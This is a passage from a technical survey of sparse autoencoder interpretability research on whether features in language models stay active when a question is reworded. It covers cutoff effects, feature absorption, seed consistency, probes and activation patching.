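The 94.1% is probably too high. The eight groups contain about 37,760 cases, which matches 295 pairs of texts with 128 selected features each. The count therefore seems to include selected features with zero or negative scores, which were never active and so could not stay active on the paraphrase.

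A check on Gemma 2 9B avoids this problem by counting only active features. It used a public JumpReLU autoencoder with about 16,000 features. Of the active features nearest their cutoffs, 61.8% switched off when the wording changed, compared with 1.5% of those farthest above them. Across all 9,174 cases, the rate works out to 24%, close to the 23% inferred from Karne's scores for a different Gemma model.

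In the JumpReLU figures, scores in the group nearest the cutoff mostly went down after rewording, from an average of 0.10 above the cutoff to 0.34 below it. If rewording raised scores as often as it lowered them, no more than about half of the features near the cutoff would drop out. The fall in scores looks like regression to the mean. A feature that barely clears its cutoff often does so because the wording happened to raise its score, and under another wording the score returns to a more usual level.

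The small shift in the invented table is only one way a feature can drop out of the selection. One of the paper's examples paraphrases "BIGBANG is one of those musical entities that transcends language" as "BIGBANG is a musical group that surpasses language barriers". A feature that ranked 128th on the original, the last place in the selection, ranked 155th on the paraphrase. In 49 cases where rare features dropped out, the median rank on the paraphrase was 158, or 30 places below the cutoff. These features had weak support on the original and even less on the paraphrase.

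A feature's margin is a useful but imperfect predictor of whether it drops out. At layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, in 73% of pairs of one feature that dropped out and one that stayed, the one that dropped out had the smaller margin, compared with 50% by chance. At six other layers, the figure was between 75% and 85%.

The tests on other models gave mixed results. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, rare features had a sensitivity of 0.987 in a small autoencoder and 0.929 in one with four times the width and four times as many active features. Sensitivity also fell in GPT-2, but from a much lower starting point. In Gemma 2 9B, sensitivity went from 0.672 to 0.647 when only the width increased, from 16,384 to 65,536.

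### Training the autoencoder to keep the ranking

If features drop out because others overtake them, an autoencoder trained on pairs of paraphrases might learn to keep them in place. The researchers added a penalty for each feature $i$ that is active on the original text $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_i\Big[\gamma-\big(a_i(x')-B_R(x')\big)\Big]_+$$

$B_R(x')$ is a smoothed average of the scores of the $R$ features just below the cutoff on the paraphrase. The bracket is zero once feature $i$'s score exceeds that average by at least $\gamma = 0.01$. Otherwise, the penalty pushes the feature's score up relative to those of the features about to displace it.

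In GPT-2, the sensitivity of rare features rose by 8.83 points, from 0.467 to 0.555, on 1,712 new pairs from texts not used to choose the method. Reconstruction error (0.880 to 0.888) and the share of the dictionary in use barely changed. Sensitivity rose by 1.7 points in Qwen and fell by 0.8 points in Gemma, so the benefit is clear only in GPT-2.

A different repair, training the autoencoder to widen the gap at the cutoff everywhere, was a more direct test of the crowding account. It cut the share of very small gaps from 54% to 27%, but the sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.585 to 0.428. Because reconstruction error also quadrupled, the result doesn't refute the crowding account, but it does show that wider gaps alone aren't enough to improve sensitivity. The successful method left the share of small gaps unchanged.

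The earlier comparison of retention rates showed that the successful method also made features more active on unrelated paraphrases. The penalty applies to every active feature, including any that respond to a particular word. Forcing a feature for "What" to stay on when the question begins with "Which city" would raise the sensitivity score but make the feature less accurate.

### Features that miss texts of their own kind

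Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, also measured how reliably features fire, but without paraphrases. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activated it, marked the activating words, and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write new passages with whatever the examples had in common. In their example, a feature fires on "watermelon" in news stories and recipes, so the model writes new sentences about watermelons. A feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it.

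The researchers avoided verbal descriptions of the features, since a vague description could lead the language model to write passages that shouldn't activate the feature. Its passages might still not match the examples it was given, so people checked the ones that had failed to activate the feature. They judged 62 of these, mixed with real activating passages and passages written for other features, without knowing which was which. They rated 79% of the failed passages "indistinguishable" from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real activating passages. Most of the failures therefore seem to be cases where the feature didn't activate on text that fits it.

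The main test used a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well, but of the 1,347 that an automatic test rated as highly interpretable, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. So a feature with a clear label may not fire on every text the label fits. People can't see this problem in the examples they usually inspect, because the feature fired on all of them.

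Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries got wider, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. The trend remained in these dictionaries after a correction for how often features fire. Tian and colleagues also found it in smaller dictionaries across seven types of autoencoder, including TopK.

The filtering could hide some of the decline. It kept only features that had a minimum number of examples and still fired when their example passages were cut to about 20 tokens. These requirements removed 51% of features at the smallest dictionary width and 79% at the largest, so the features left in wide dictionaries had passed a stricter selection.

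This test's main limitation for studying rewording is that the new passages can repeat the word that activates the feature. A feature that responds only to the word "capital" could score 1.0, because every new passage would probably contain "capital". It could still switch off when a question asks for the "seat of government". A high score means that a feature is reliable on texts that resemble its examples, and that resemblance may include wording.

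### Why the two studies differ

The two studies' results seem to conflict on both width and the number of active features. In GPT-2, width had almost no effect on sensitivity, and more active features meant lower sensitivity, while Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity clearly declined with width and rose with more active features.

The disagreement about width is smaller than it looks. The GPT-2 dictionaries had at most 12,288 features, while the smallest in the large Gemma comparison had 65,000. Tian and colleagues found a decline of about seven points over four doublings of width, or a little under two points per doubling. The other study, in its check on Gemma 2 9B with $k$ fixed at 64, found a decline of 2.5 points over two doublings, or 1.25 per doubling. The tests are too different for an exact comparison, but these two rates are similar, and GPT-2 is the exception.

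The choice of features probably explains some of the rest. In a million-feature dictionary with 107 active at a time, the average feature fires on about one token in 10,000. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* excludes features that fire on fewer than one vector in 200. If wider dictionaries mainly add very rare features, and these are the unreliable ones, the GPT-2 experiment's average would leave out most of the loss in reliability.

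The type of autoencoder may partly explain the second contradiction. The Gemma dictionaries use JumpReLU, where other features can't displace a feature from the active set. But Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity generally rose with the number of active features across their seven autoencoder types, so how features are selected can't be the whole explanation.

How each study picks its cases seems to matter more. Two thirds of Tian and colleagues' example passages are the ones that activate a feature most strongly, and the new passages imitate these examples. Lowering the cutoff to admit more features puts those strong cases further above it, and sensitivity rises. The GPT-2 study counts every active feature, however weak, and a larger $k$ brings in more weak ones. Both trends could therefore hold in the same autoencoder.

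Comparing the sets of features active on reworded questions is closer to the GPT-2 study's approach, since the Jaccard score also counts weak features as much as strong ones. Following one strong feature, such as the one for Australia, is closer to Tian and colleagues' case.

### Specific features that replace general ones

A wider dictionary can divide one broad feature into several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a single punctuation feature that splits into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. Before the split, "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Name the capital of Australia." share the punctuation feature at their last token, but afterwards the first activates the question mark feature and the second activates the full stop feature.

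Splitting is fairly harmless if the narrow features together cover everything the broad one did. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a worse case, in which the broad feature remains but fails to fire on some of the inputs it appears to cover. One feature in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary seemed to be a good detector of words that start with "S", but it did not fire on "short". A feature specific to that word fired instead.

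The "short" feature still gave the model the information that the word starts with S. Its direction contains a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but on this word the "short" feature was about five times as strong as the main feature usually is, so the two contributions were about equal. When the researchers switched off the "short" feature, the model became much worse at naming the first letter, but switching it off had no significant effect if they first removed the "starts with S" component from it.

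This is called feature absorption, and sparsity causes it. Suppose one feature always comes with another, as "short" always comes with "starts with S", and each has its own direction of length 1, at right angles to the other. Representing them separately takes two active features with a total strength of 2. A single feature that points along the diagonal can represent both with a strength of $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$, so the reconstruction is just as good and the sparsity penalty is lower. The general feature then has to stay off in these cases, or its direction would be added twice. Chanin and colleagues tested this by training an autoencoder on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one occurred only together with a more general one, the general feature stayed off whenever the specific one was present.

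A dictionary might have one feature for Australia and another for Australian politics. "What is the capital of Australia?" would activate the first, but "Which city is the seat of Australia's federal government?" might activate only the second, because its direction already includes Australia. If we compared only the sets of active features, we would conclude that the rewording had lost the country, even though the reconstruction still contained it.

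Matching features by direction, as suggested for near-duplicates, would probably miss this. The "short" feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, below the matching threshold of 0.7. A better check is to train a simple classifier on the model's own vectors to detect whether a question is about Australia, and then look for questions where the classifier correctly detects Australia but the Australia feature is off. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter test to families of concepts. It counts absorption as complete when the main features are all off and another feature supplies at least 40% of the classifier's signal.

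Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, at higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) also associates a small number of active features with high absorption. Tian and colleagues found the same pattern for sensitivity. They describe absorption as a special case of low sensitivity, but did not measure how much of the decline in sensitivity it explains. Because of absorption, reducing the number of active features is not a safe way to avoid dropouts at the cutoff. It may leave fewer weak features to lose, but it increases the pressure on the autoencoder to merge general features into specific ones.

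The measured rates apply to the first letters of single words, and the method works only up to layer 17 of that model, so the rates can't be used to estimate how often a country feature is absent because of absorption. Even within those limits, they are probably too low, because the method misses cases where several features share the absorbed direction and cases where the general feature is weakened without switching off, which Grandien and colleagues call a soft form of absorption. This weakening also matters when comparing active sets, because a weakened feature is closer to its cutoff and a paraphrase can more easily switch it off.

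### Features that ought to change

Some features should switch off when the wording changes. The dictionary in Chanin and colleagues' study has a feature for the word "short" in its various spellings, and other features in the same family of dictionaries distinguish a lower-case "l" from a capital "L". If a paraphrase replaces "short" with "brief", the "short" feature should switch off. Sensitivity scores count this as a failure, so *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* warns that sensitivity is not a test of meaning.

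Mei and Ma measured how much the features active at a word depend on the text around it. They altered 1,000 prompts and compared the active features at the same word before and after, in 27 autoencoders for eight models. Replacing a word elsewhere in the prompt, such as "Maya" with "Olivia", switched off 13.3% of the active features on average, and adding punctuation switched off 18.7%. Reformatting the prompt or adding an unrelated sentence, such as one about an office window, switched off 45% to 49%.

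These edits are not paraphrases, and the smallest loss came from the edit that most clearly changes what the sentence says. Some of the replaced words may also have come after the word where the features were read, and so could not have affected them. But when a sentence was added, the original stayed word for word, and almost half the features active at the same point in it still switched off. When Mei and Ma blocked attention to the inserted text in the Pythia model, where the response to added text was especially strong, the changes shrank to less than a tenth of their size. The features had mostly responded to information from the new sentence. That may be correct behaviour for a feature that tracks the wider context, and it means that a polite preamble could change which features are active more than rewording the question would.

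The control prompts can help separate such features from misses. Suppose a feature is on for "What is the capital of Australia?" and off for "Which city is Australia's capital?". If it is also on for "What is the capital of Canada?" and off for "Which city is Canada's capital?", it probably follows the phrasing, and its switching off is harmless. If it is off for both Canada questions but on for most other rewordings of the Australia question, it probably follows the country and should have stayed on. For a feature that should have stayed on, a score just below the cutoff points to a small shift, while a score far below it, with a more specific feature active instead, points to absorption.

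## Does the instability lie in the model or in the sparse autoencoder?

The set of active features can change only if the model's vector changes, but a change in the set doesn't show how far the vector moved. When two wordings of the Australia question share few features, the model may have encoded them differently, or it may have produced nearly the same vector for both and the autoencoder broke the two vectors into different features. Karne acknowledges the second possibility, noting that when a feature fails to fire, a more general one may fire in its place, so the content may still be there.

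### Nearby vectors with different features

Suppose the model's vectors have only two numbers, so each is an arrow of length 1 on a flat page. A dictionary has features at 20°, 50° and 80°. A TopK rule keeps only the highest-scoring feature, which is the one closest in angle to the arrow.

The original wording produces an arrow at 34° and the paraphrase an arrow at 36°. The first is 14° from the 20° feature and 16° from the 50° feature, so the 20° feature is active. For the second arrow the distances are reversed, so the 50° feature is active. The Jaccard similarity is 0, although the arrows are only 2° apart. The decoder reconstructs the two arrows with length 0.97 at 20° and 50°, so the tips of the reconstructions are 0.50 apart, compared with 0.035 for the arrows themselves.

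An autoencoder trained from another random start might place its features at 5°, 35° and 65°. Both arrows would then activate the 35° feature, and the score would be 1.

| Angles of the two arrows | Difference | Jaccard, first dictionary | Jaccard, second dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34° and 36° | 2° | 0 | 1 |
| 22° and 48° | 26° | 0 | 1 |

Only the angle between the model's vectors shows whether they were close, because each dictionary gives both pairs the same score. With dozens of active features, a single swap of this kind would lower the score only slightly, but many swaps could lower it substantially.

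### How far two dictionaries agree

The two dictionaries in the sketch have no feature in common, and real ones also differ a good deal. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They paired the features of two dictionaries one-to-one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

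By this rule, two dictionaries of 131,000 features each for Meta's Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features. Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features each for Pythia-160M shared 42%. Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine Pythia dictionaries, each trained from a different seed, about 35% of the features in one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

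Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, report a much higher figure, 0.80, for TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M. Their measure is the average cosine similarity under the best one-to-one pairing $M$ of the $n$ decoder directions in each dictionary:

$$\mathrm{MCC}(A,B)=\frac{1}{n}\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\frac{|a_i\cdot b_j|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_j\rVert}$$

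A score of 0.80 is the average cosine across pairs, not the share of features that reappear. If half the pairs had a cosine of 1 and half had 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass a threshold of 0.7. Song and colleagues also used a dictionary half as wide as Paulo and Belrose's and picked the training settings that gave the highest consistency. Still, 83% of their pairs had a cosine of at least 0.58, so the difference in measure probably doesn't explain all of the higher agreement.

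The share of features that reappear depends heavily on the dictionary's width. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) matched features one-to-one with a cosine above 0.7 and found that 93.3% reappeared, but its dictionary had only 15 features and was trained on averages over whole sentences. The result is weak evidence that features would be as stable in a dictionary of 16,000 or more.

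The studies disagree about which type of autoencoder is most stable. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with ReLU autoencoders than with TopK, while Song and colleagues found the most with TopK and BatchTopK. This may be partly because many features in Song and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries hardly ever fired, lowering the average. In their TopK dictionaries too, the average cosine similarity between matched features was 0.51 for those that rarely fired and 0.96 for those that fired most often.

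### Unstable features in a stable region

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time. For each feature in one autoencoder, they found the closest decoder direction in each of the other 95 and counted a match if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7. Several features could match the same direction, but requiring one-to-one matches gave nearly identical results. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

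About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%.

Automatic descriptions of the unstable features mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable ones, and mentioned phrases much less often. Removing the unstable features also damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions far less than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their lower frequency.

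Individual unstable features rarely reappeared from run to run, but together they occupied much the same region of the vector space each time. In a plane, for example, any two different directions can serve as axes, so two autoencoders can find the same plane and still choose different features. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Of 100 true features, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

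In GPT-2, however, the unstable features occupied a large region, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, compared with 80% for stable features. A random 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of a typical vector, so some overlap between runs is expected by chance. The researchers also acknowledge that the plane mechanism may not explain every unstable feature.

### Why seed stability and paraphrase stability can come apart

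A feature can be stable across training seeds but unstable under rewording without any fault in the model or the autoencoder. For example, a feature for the question mark or the word "capital" might reappear with every seed, yet switch off whenever a rewording removes that mark or word.

A feature can also be stable across rewordings but not across autoencoders. Suppose the model represents countries in a region where different autoencoders learn different axes. One autoencoder might have a feature for Australia and New Zealand, and another might have one for Australia and Canada. Neither feature would appear in the other autoencoder, but if the model produces nearly the same vector for both wordings of the Australia question, each feature could still fire on both wordings.

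Seed-unstable features can't explain much of the observed dropout, though they may well be less stable under rewording on average, since many of them respond to fragments of words. In the GPT-2 experiment, an unstable feature fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, so about three of the 64 features active at a time were unstable. A paraphrase that switched off all three would remove less than 5% of the active set, far below the roughly 23% that Karne's scores imply for a different model and type of autoencoder.

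The low seed overlap therefore doesn't invalidate a paraphrase score, but it is a reason to repeat the measurement with several autoencoders trained on the same layer from different seeds. If they all give similar scores for the same pairs of questions, the differences between their features matter little. Public collections may not be enough for this test. The developers of Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in it started from the same random seed.

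### Comparing the model's own vectors

The most direct check is to compare the model's vectors without using the autoencoder. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) made this comparison at the final token in nine models with 4 to 16 billion parameters, in *Invariant Features in Language Models*. Their "features" are directions in the model's vector space, not entries in an autoencoder's dictionary.

They built 1,400 groups of prompts, some of them factual questions. One group starts from "What is the official language of France?". It includes rewordings such as "Which language holds official status in France?", questions on the same topic such as "What is the national currency of France?", and unrelated questions. For each group, the researchers looked for directions $v$ along which changes of meaning move the vector a lot and rewordings move it little:

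$$S_{\text{meaning}}\,v=\lambda\,S_{\text{wording}}\,v$$

Each matrix $S$ summarises how the vector moves under one kind of change, and a large $\lambda$ marks a direction along which the vector changes with meaning. The directions with the largest $\lambda$ form what the paper calls the invariant part of the vector, and the other directions form the remainder.

The researchers then replaced one part of a question's vector with the same part from another prompt in its group and let the model continue. They measured how much the next-word probabilities changed, using the KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. The results for Llama-3-8B are typical of the nine models:

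| Part replaced | Taken from a rewording | Taken from a prompt with another meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant part | 0.040 | 0.360 |
| Remainder | 0.138 | 0.114 |

Based on the top row, the model's vectors seem to have a component that is nearly the same for both wordings and different for other questions. If many features switched off while this component did not change, the dictionary would be the more likely cause. But in the bottom row, the two wordings also differ inside the model, before any autoencoder is involved. Taking the remainder from a rewording changed the output more than three times as much as taking the invariant component. We should therefore expect some features to drop out even with a perfect dictionary.

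The method makes an invariant part easy to find because it fits each group's directions to only ten rewordings, which can cover only a few of the thousands of directions in which a vector can move. The swaps are much better evidence than the fit itself because they used prompts held back from the fitting. The method also fits the directions separately for each group, so the results don't show that a single set of directions separates fact from wording for all questions.

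For a feature study, a plainer number would be useful alongside the Jaccard score. It compares the distance between the two wordings with the distance between two facts:

$$\rho=\frac{\lVert x_{\text{original}}-x_{\text{reworded}}\rVert}{\lVert x_{\text{original}}-x_{\text{other country}}\rVert}$$

The question about the other country keeps the original wording. If $\rho$ is well below 1 and few features stay active after the rewording, that suggests the instability lies in the dictionary. A high $\rho$ is harder to interpret. Most of the distance may come from things that don't affect the answer, as Elazar and colleagues suspected for BERT, and the country could account for only a small part of a long vector.

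### A probe beside a feature

A linear probe avoids this by using a weighted sum of all the numbers in the model's vector to detect one piece of information. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, compared such probes with single autoencoder features in Gemma 2. The task was to tell from the final token whether a question could be answered from the accompanying passage. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, to train the probes and to search a dictionary of 131,000 features for the best ones.

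On new questions from the same dataset, the best features were right about 80% of the time and the probes about 90%, so the model's vector contained information that no single feature fully captured. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison is slightly unfair, because a probe can adjust thousands of weights to the task, while a feature has only a scale and an offset to adjust.

They also tested five variations of the prompt. The default told the model to answer the question from the passage. One variation asked it to "respond to the query that follows", and another replaced "Passage" and "Question" with "Excerpt" and "Inquiry". Neither the features nor the probe became noticeably less accurate.

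This is encouraging, but it is a mild test of rewording because the wording of the question stayed the same. The measure also used continuous feature scores from before the cutoff, so a feature could fall below its cutoff under one of the templates with almost no effect on the result. This suggests that a paraphrase study should also check the scores of features that turn off after rewording. If such a feature's score still separates Australia questions from others, the cutoff is the problem.

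Both methods were unreliable on other kinds of data. Features chosen on SQuAD did badly on a set of yes/no questions, and the probe did badly on questions about celebrities. But when the researchers searched each dataset separately, they found a feature with over 80% accuracy for each one. So the dictionary contained useful features for the new data, but the search on SQuAD had missed them.

For the Australia question, a researcher could train a probe to detect the country from some wordings and test it on others. If the probe detects Australia where the Australia feature is off, the model still represents the country and the sparse autoencoder has missed it, perhaps through absorption. If the probe fails too, the model may encode the country differently in the new wording, or the probe may have learned the old wording instead of the country. One failed probe is weak evidence, because the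 performance of Heindrich and colleagues' probes on new data varied a great deal with the choice of training examples. The researcher should therefore train on several wordings and repeat the test with different training samples.

### The part that no feature captures

The features never account for the whole vector. If $e$ is the reconstruction error, then $x=\hat{x}+e$, and the difference between wordings $A$ and $B$ has two parts:

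$$x_A-x_B=(\hat{x}_A-\hat{x}_B)+(e_A-e_B)$$

The Jaccard score does not measure the second part. In the sketch, the second dictionary rebuilds the arrows at 22° and 48° as the same arrow at 35°. The features and their strengths are identical, so the whole 26° difference is in the error.

In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 autoencoders, the features explained between 83% and 90% of the variance, which left 10% to 17% in the error. To judge whether that error matters, we should compare it with the difference between two wordings rather than with the whole vector. On a scale where a typical vector's squared distance from the average is 1, an autoencoder that explains 89% of the variance leaves errors with a squared length of about 0.11. Two unrelated errors of that size would be separated by a squared distance of about 0.22. If the model's vectors for the two wordings were only 0.2 apart on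 the same scale, the features could miss the difference entirely or show one much larger than the model's.

A study should therefore report, for each pair, the distances between the vectors, between the reconstructions and between the errors. If the reconstructions are further apart than the vectors, the dictionary has added to the difference, as the first dictionary did in the sketch. The study could also usefully train the country probe on the errors alone. If the probe can detect Australia in them, a missing Australia feature is not evidence that the model has stopped representing the country.

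A small reconstruction error would not make the features themselves trustworthy. Song and colleagues show that two TopK dictionaries must agree, apart from order and scale, under ideal conditions, including almost no reconstruction error and at most one sparse list of features for each vector. Real autoencoders have larger errors, and agreement between their dictionaries improves more slowly than reconstruction does. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B on different amounts of data and compared them with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the reference, but only 2% of features matched under a strict one-to-one rule. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

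### The same test on a model with random weights

A model with random weights has learned no facts, so any features that the two Australia questions share in it must come from the words, their positions and the model's architecture. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on ordinary Pythia models and on versions with random weights. They had a language model describe a sample of features from each and tested whether the descriptions predicted which tokens activated those features.

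In the larger models, features from the random versions scored about as well as those from the trained ones. A control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared scored close to chance, so the test could detect a complete lack of structure. But features in the random versions tended to respond to only one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

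When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the features that were stable across seeds disappeared, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. This suggests that the stable features in the trained model depend on something it learned.

The design Heap and colleagues used could also test paraphrases, although they did not do this. The best version for this test keeps the trained token embeddings, so that words with similar embeddings remain similar, and randomises everything else. The random model needs its own autoencoder, trained with the same settings. Its raw overlap could be very high, because features that respond to single tokens, such as the question mark, would fire on every question that contains them. The comparison should therefore use the fact effect from the control prompts, which measures how much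 overlap a reworded question gains by keeping the same country. If that gain is as large in the random model as in the trained one, it comes from the repeated word "Australia" rather than from any knowledge stored in the model.

### Which pattern points where

Suppose the two wordings have a low overlap. The checks would then point in these directions:

| Check | Points to the model | Points to the dictionary |
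|---|---|---|
| Raw vectors | Wordings as far apart as questions about different countries | Wordings much closer than that |
| Country probe | Fails on the new wording, even after training on several others | Works where the country feature is off |
| Other seeds | The same pairs score low in every dictionary | Scores for the same pair vary widely |
| Reconstructions | About as far apart as the vectors | Much further apart than the vectors |
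| Random weights | Trained model loses more features than the random one | Both lose about the same share |

The last row is the weakest evidence, because changing the words also changes the vectors of a random model. A similar loss in the trained and random models would show only that training isn't needed to explain it. The first row can also mislead, because the vectors for two wordings can be far apart for reasons unrelated to the fact. If the raw vectors are far apart but the probe works, the model probably still represents the country, and the vectors differ in something else, such as the form of the expected answer.

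The results so far suggest that the instability lies partly in the model and partly in the sparse autoencoder. The swaps in Llama-3-8B show that wording changes the model's vectors in ways that affect its next word, so the autoencoder can't be the only cause. But in the Gemma 2 9B test described earlier, features close to their cutoffs switched off far more often than those well above them, so the cutoffs probably account for a good part of the dropout.

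## Do the features that change affect the answer?

A rewording can switch a feature off without changing anything that matters for the answer. Researchers run the sparse autoencoder separately from the language model, on a copy of the activation vector. When a feature near its cutoff switches off, the vector the model uses stays nearly the same.

A strong correlation between low feature overlap and changed answers would not show that the change in features caused the change in answers. The lost features may have carried information needed for the original answer. But a clumsy rewording could also disturb the features at the final token and, separately, affect the answer through the vectors at earlier tokens. Or the model may have learned some facts poorly, which could make both its features and its answers less stable. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to change the features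 while keeping the wording fixed, then check whether the answer changes.

### How often a rewording changes the answer

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on four benchmarks of factual questions and mathematics. Overall accuracy usually changed only modestly between wordings, but the models switched between right and wrong on many individual questions, with mismatch rates reaching more than 23%. Overall accuracy changes little because the gains and losses mostly cancel. If 12 questions in 100 go from right to wrong and 11 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by one point although 23 results have changed.

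The models often answered at least one paraphrase correctly. According to the paper, this suggests that they have the knowledge but retrieve it unreliably. Yu and colleagues report results consistent with this. They gave Qwen3-8B up to eight paraphrases of each question in SimpleQuestions, written by DeepSeek-V3, which had not been trained to write paraphrases that cause errors. The model answered 22% of the paraphrases correctly. It got at least one paraphrase right for 42% of the questions, but all of them right for only 6%. Some of the 42% must be lucky guesses, since the model had up to eight chances at each question.

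Their adversarial paraphrases give higher error rates than ordinary rewording would. The strongest model they tested was GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. Depending on the benchmark, a single paraphrase turned 6% to 10% of GPT-5's correct answers into wrong ones, and at least one of five did so for 15% to 26%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ranges were 35% to 55% with a single paraphrase and 71% to 87% with at least one of five.

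The adversarial training explains less of this than one might expect. On TruthfulQA, paraphrases from the untrained generator turned 34% of Llama's correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 55% for the trained generator. But an error counted only if a judge model had accepted the paraphrase as faithful, and the untrained generator produced fewer faithful paraphrases (65% against 87%). Dividing by those shares gives error rates among faithful paraphrases of roughly 53% and 63%. The correction is rough because the shares come from the whole benchmark, not just the questions Llama had answered correctly. TruthfulQA is also designed to elicit errors from models.

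Like BERT-large in the ParaRel tests, a newer model can give consistent answers that are wrong. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, measured how often the most common answer appeared across ten paraphrases. After they removed about a third of the parameters of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, it named the sun as the largest planet in six of the ten. The original model had given varied answers, including Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn. This is weak evidence about models in general, because it comes from 50 prompts per test and from a company studying its own compression method.

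*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) uses a stricter test of knowledge, including a question for a given model only if the model answers both the original and an independent paraphrase correctly. This makes sense in a study of how models respond to pressure, because errors from missing knowledge would otherwise be mixed with errors caused by pressure. But a feature study also needs the pairs where the model answers only one of the two wordings correctly.

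### Putting one feature back

Activation patching is the standard way to test whether an internal change affects the output. Run the model on wording $A$ and record the strength of feature $i$ at a chosen layer and token. Then run it on wording $B$, pause at the same point, and move the vector so that the feature has the strength it had under $A$:

$$x_B' = x_B + \big(f_i(x_A)-f_i(x_B)\big)\,d_i$$

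As before, $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction. The rest of the vector stays the same, including the part that no feature captures. The model then finishes its computation from the altered vector.

The effect is easiest to see in a margin, the difference between the log-probabilities of two competing answers. For the Australia question, this could be the log-probability of "Canberra" minus that of "Sydney". A positive margin means that the model prefers Canberra. The recovery is the share of the change in margin that the patch undoes:

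$$R=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_B}{m_A-m_B}$$

Suppose the margin is 3 under the original wording and −1 under the paraphrase, so the model switches to Sydney. If restoring the capital-cities feature raises the paraphrase's margin to 1, the recovery is (1 + 1)/(3 + 1), or 50%. A recovery of zero means restoring the feature made no difference, and a negative one means it pushed the model further from its original answer.

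Patching the whole final-token vector also helps, because it shows how much any set of features there could recover. If it restores only 60% of the margin, the other 40% depends on the vectors at earlier tokens, which later layers can still use. Researchers should also restore all the changed features together, because later layers don't simply add up their separate effects. Two features might each recover 10% alone but 50% together if each has little effect without the other.

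The swaps in Llama-3-8B described earlier were a form of patching, but they replaced whole groups of directions, so they did not identify any autoencoder feature as the cause.

### One question about a chest X-ray

Sadanandan and Behzadan patched a single feature in MedGemma-4B, Google's medical model for images and text. They collected 158 pairs of yes/no questions, each pair about the same X-ray, that the model answered in opposite ways even though an automatic measure rated the wordings as nearly identical in meaning. They read the features at the final token in layer 17, using an autoencoder trained on the general-purpose Gemma model. The autoencoder reconstructed MedGemma's vectors almost perfectly.

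In one pair of questions, the model answered yes to "Is there pleural effusion?" and no to "Is pleural fluid present?" (Pleural effusion is a build-up of fluid around the lungs.) Feature 3818 was off for the first question and had a strength of 268 for the second.

| | "Is there pleural effusion?" | "Is pleural fluid present?" | Second question, feature 3818 patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 3818 | 0 | 268 | 0 |
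| Yes–no margin | 8.75 | −0.625 | 2.0 |
| Answer | yes | no | yes |

The rewording lowered the margin by 9.375 and the patch raised it by 2.625, so the recovery was 28%. Ten randomly chosen features that had barely changed in this case recovered 8% on average. (The paper defines the change in a feature as original minus paraphrase and then subtracts it, which would double feature 3818 instead of removing it. This is probably a slip in the description, and the table assumes that the patch returned the feature to zero.)

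The return to "yes" is weak evidence of the features' effect, because the paraphrase's margin was only slightly below zero and a recovery of 7% was enough to reverse the answer. Even the average control feature, which recovered 8%, would have moved the margin to about +0.1. It is more useful to compare the 28% recovery with the 8% from controls. The remaining 72% of the shift is unexplained.

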